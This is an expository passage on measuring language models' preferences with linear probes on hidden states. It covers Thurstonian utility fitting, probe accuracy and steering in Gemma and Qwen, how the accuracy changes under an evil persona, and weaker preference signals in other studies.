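Preference strength has no natural unit or zero, so researchers must first construct a numerical target from choices. *Utility Engineering* (2025) used a Thurstonian model of choice, which gives each outcome a utility with a mean and a variance. The probability of preferring one outcome to another depends on the difference between their means divided by their combined noise, as in Dehaene's account of number comparison. Linear probes on hidden states predicted the means and variances, and in larger models the probes' accuracy at predicting choices approached that of utilities fitted separately to each outcome.

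The paper also modelled the utility of N units of a good as a·ln N + b, which often fitted the choices very well. This logarithm describes how the models value quantities but doesn't show how they represent the number N. A decoded utility is also a poor guide to quantity, because an error of δ in utility multiplies the implied N by exp(δ/a). If a is 0.5, overestimating utility by 0.25 raises the implied N by 65%.

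Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, carried out most of the checks described above. They had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose between pairs of tasks, fitted a utility to each task, and trained ridge regression probes to predict the utilities of 4,000 tasks. On 1,000 new tasks, the predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. When they left out a whole topic, such as coding, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.87. Both probes did better than a probe on a separate text encoder, so the task descriptions alone did not account for the results.

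If predictions and utilities are roughly normal, correlations of 0.87 and 0.94 mean the probe would order two random tasks correctly about 83% and 89% of the time. It would do worse on tasks with nearly equal utilities.

In Gemma, adding the probe's direction to one task's tokens and subtracting it from the other's moved the probability of choosing the first task from about 1% to 99% as the strength varied, while a random direction had no effect. The intervention worked best at layer 23, although the probe generalised best at layer 32, so the layer with the most accurate reading may not be the best place to intervene.

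A preference decoder's accuracy also depends on the role the model is playing. Gilg and colleagues trained their probe on the default assistant, then told the model to adopt an evil persona whose utilities correlated with the assistant's at −0.15. The probe's readings correlated with the persona's utilities at 0.24. The probe partly tracked the change in preferences, but a user who expected its original accuracy would have been badly misled.

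Other preference signals are weaker. *Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models* (2026) studied fixed word orders such as "salt and pepper". It used a text corpus to estimate how strongly people favour each order, and the best linear probe of Qwen3-4B predicted this strength with a correlation of 0.58. A probe using about 12 of the 2,560 dimensions had a correlation of 0.52.

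Kirin tried to decode which of two replies a person had preferred, using a looped transformer, a model that passes its hidden states through the same layers several times. The linear probe was right for about 61% of new pairs and a nonlinear one for about 65%, whereas the first version of the paper had reported 84.5% and 95.2%. This task is harder than the one Gilg and colleagues set, because a model must make its own choice before it can answer but does not need to compute which reply a particular person would like.
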